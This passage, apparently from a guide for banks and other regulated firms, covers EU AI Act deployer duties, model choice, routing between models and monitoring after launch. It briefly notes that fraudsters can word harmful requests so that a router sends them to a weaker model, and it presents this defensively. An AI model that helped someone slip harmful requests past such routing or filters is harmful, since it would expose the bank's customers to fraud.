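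Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for duties on this type of high-risk system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers will then have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, report risks and incidents, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness must assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

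According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that are under their control for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with their other regulatory records. A bank using a closed model should therefore make sure its contract gives it the logs it needs.

Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a general system so that the system becomes high-risk, even without changing the weights. For example, if someone adds a line to the mortgage assistant's instructions telling it to assess whether each customer would qualify for a larger loan, the bank could take on a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation and a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. This applies equally to open-weight and closed models.

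Fine-tuning can also make the bank the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Google trained Gemma 3 12B on 12 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each would use 200 million tokens, or about one sixty-thousandth as many. Ordinary fine-tuning of a large model therefore won't cross this threshold.

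A bank that builds on an open-weight model may get less documentation. Providers of general-purpose models must give information to companies that build on those models, but providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

The 2026 amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Tests with invented customers, such as Emily Clarke and Fatima Hussain, largely avoid the need for that legal basis because they don't require data on real people's ethnicity.

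### Medicine and law

Under the privacy law HIPAA, an American hospital generally needs a contract called a business associate agreement to send identifiable patient data to an outside company. This applies whether the company is a closed provider or a cloud host for open-weight models. A hospital that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need that contract but must still secure the data.

Whether an assistant is also a medical device depends mainly on what it is for. US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify for that exemption. A hospital that turns a general model into a diagnostic tool can't assume that the model's developer has obtained clearance, and may have to obtain it itself. The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in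 medical devices until August 2028.

Lawyers must check what they file. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers submitted a brief citing cases invented by ChatGPT and then stood by those citations. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association says that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task, and that lawyers need a client's informed consent before they put confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter. Running the model in-house helps with confidentiality, but lawyers still have to check that the cases exist.

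All of the duties in this table stay with the deployer, whichever kind of model it chooses.

| Duty | What the choice of model changes |
|---|---|
| Give customers accurate information | Nothing |
| Avoid discrimination | Open weights allow internal tests and edits |
| Protect personal data | Own machines need no contract with a model provider or host |
| Oversee and monitor a high-risk system | A closed provider may hold some of the logs |
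| Keep a medical device as approved | Open weights are easier to freeze |
| Check legal work before filing it | Nothing |

### Splitting the work

The bank can use different models for different questions. Sugihara and colleagues favour combining open and proprietary models, although much of their evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

The small model that failed the bank's error limit might be good enough for part of the job. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 test questions involved sums of money or deadlines, and the model made all 12 of its serious errors on those. It made none on the other 1,800, which included questions about opening hours and changing an address. The 95% upper limit on its serious error rate for that second group is about 0.17%, well below the bank's limit. Because the bank chose this group after seeing the results, it should repeat the test with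 new questions.

The bank would also need a router, a program that decides which model gets each question. Of 100,000 monthly queries, 40,000 would involve money or deadlines. If the router sent 2% of these to the small model by mistake, that model would get about eight of the 800 seriously wrong. The closed model would get about two of the 800 seriously wrong, assuming its three errors also came from the harder questions. The split would therefore add about six serious errors a month.

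Sending simple questions to the small model saves the closed model's 6p charge on 60,000 queries, or £3,600 a month. If the small model's server and upkeep cost £9,000 a month, the bank loses money until it gets about 250,000 queries a month in total. At the bank's present volume, a better reason for the split is that the small model could keep answering simple questions if the closed one became unavailable.

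To protect privacy, the bank could instead split the questions so that those about customers' accounts stay on its own machines, but these are often the questions about money that the small model gets wrong. Ordinary software could look up the rate and calculate the charge, so that either model only has to explain the £8,000 charge. This would remove many serious errors, but the model could still misunderstand which charge the customer was asking about.

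Both models must pass the tests for harmful requests, because a fraudster can word a request so that the router treats it as simple.

### Monitoring after launch

Specialists usually monitor an assistant by reviewing a random sample of its replies, but serious errors are too rare to show up reliably in a small sample. If the bank reviews 500 replies a month and 0.1% contain a serious error, it will find one about every two months. If the rate rises to 0.5%, it will still find none in about 8% of months.

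Monitoring therefore needs to cover rare, damaging events as well as average performance, a point that Morrison Foerster also draws from the OCC's framework. Software can check every sum in a reply against the bank's calculation. Reviewers can then concentrate on refusals, replies that fail this check, and conversations after which the customer phoned the bank. They should still read a random sample of replies, because targeted checks find only the kinds of error that someone thought to look for.

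To catch bias, the bank needs to rerun its counterfactual pairs regularly on the live system.

For each incident, the log should record the question, the reply, the exact model version, the instructions, the retrieved passages and the filters' decisions. If a reviewer discovers that the assistant has been quoting the 6% charge from the withdrawn mortgage terms, the bank needs these records to find every customer who received a figure based on those terms and correct it, rather than only fixing the document and waiting for complaints.

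Six months of logs may not be enough, because customers in Britain can generally take a complaint to the Financial Ombudsman up to six years after the event, and sometimes later. But data-protection law doesn't let the bank keep every conversation indefinitely just in case. The bank could keep replies that quoted a charge for longer than replies about opening hours.

Zhou recommends using a "golden" set of questions with known answers, and separate sets for harmful requests, bias and attacks, to retest the system after a change to the model, documents or filters. The framework draws on published research and experience with one clinical research product, so it is reasonable but unproven.

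A bank that updates its documents every day can't repeat its whole evaluation each time. It could automatically run a few hundred fixed questions after each update, including some whose answers have just changed and some harmful requests. The bank should repeat the full evaluation against the original limits whenever the model version, instructions or filter changes. When a closed provider changes its filter without notice, the first sign may be a rise in refusals, so the bank should track refusals daily.

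The bank should also decide in advance when to switch the assistant off. One trigger might be two customers receiving the same invented fee in one day. Another might be any serious error on the fixed questions that the assistant didn't make before. Staff on duty need the authority to switch it off without waiting for a committee, and they should practise doing so with real traffic before they need to.
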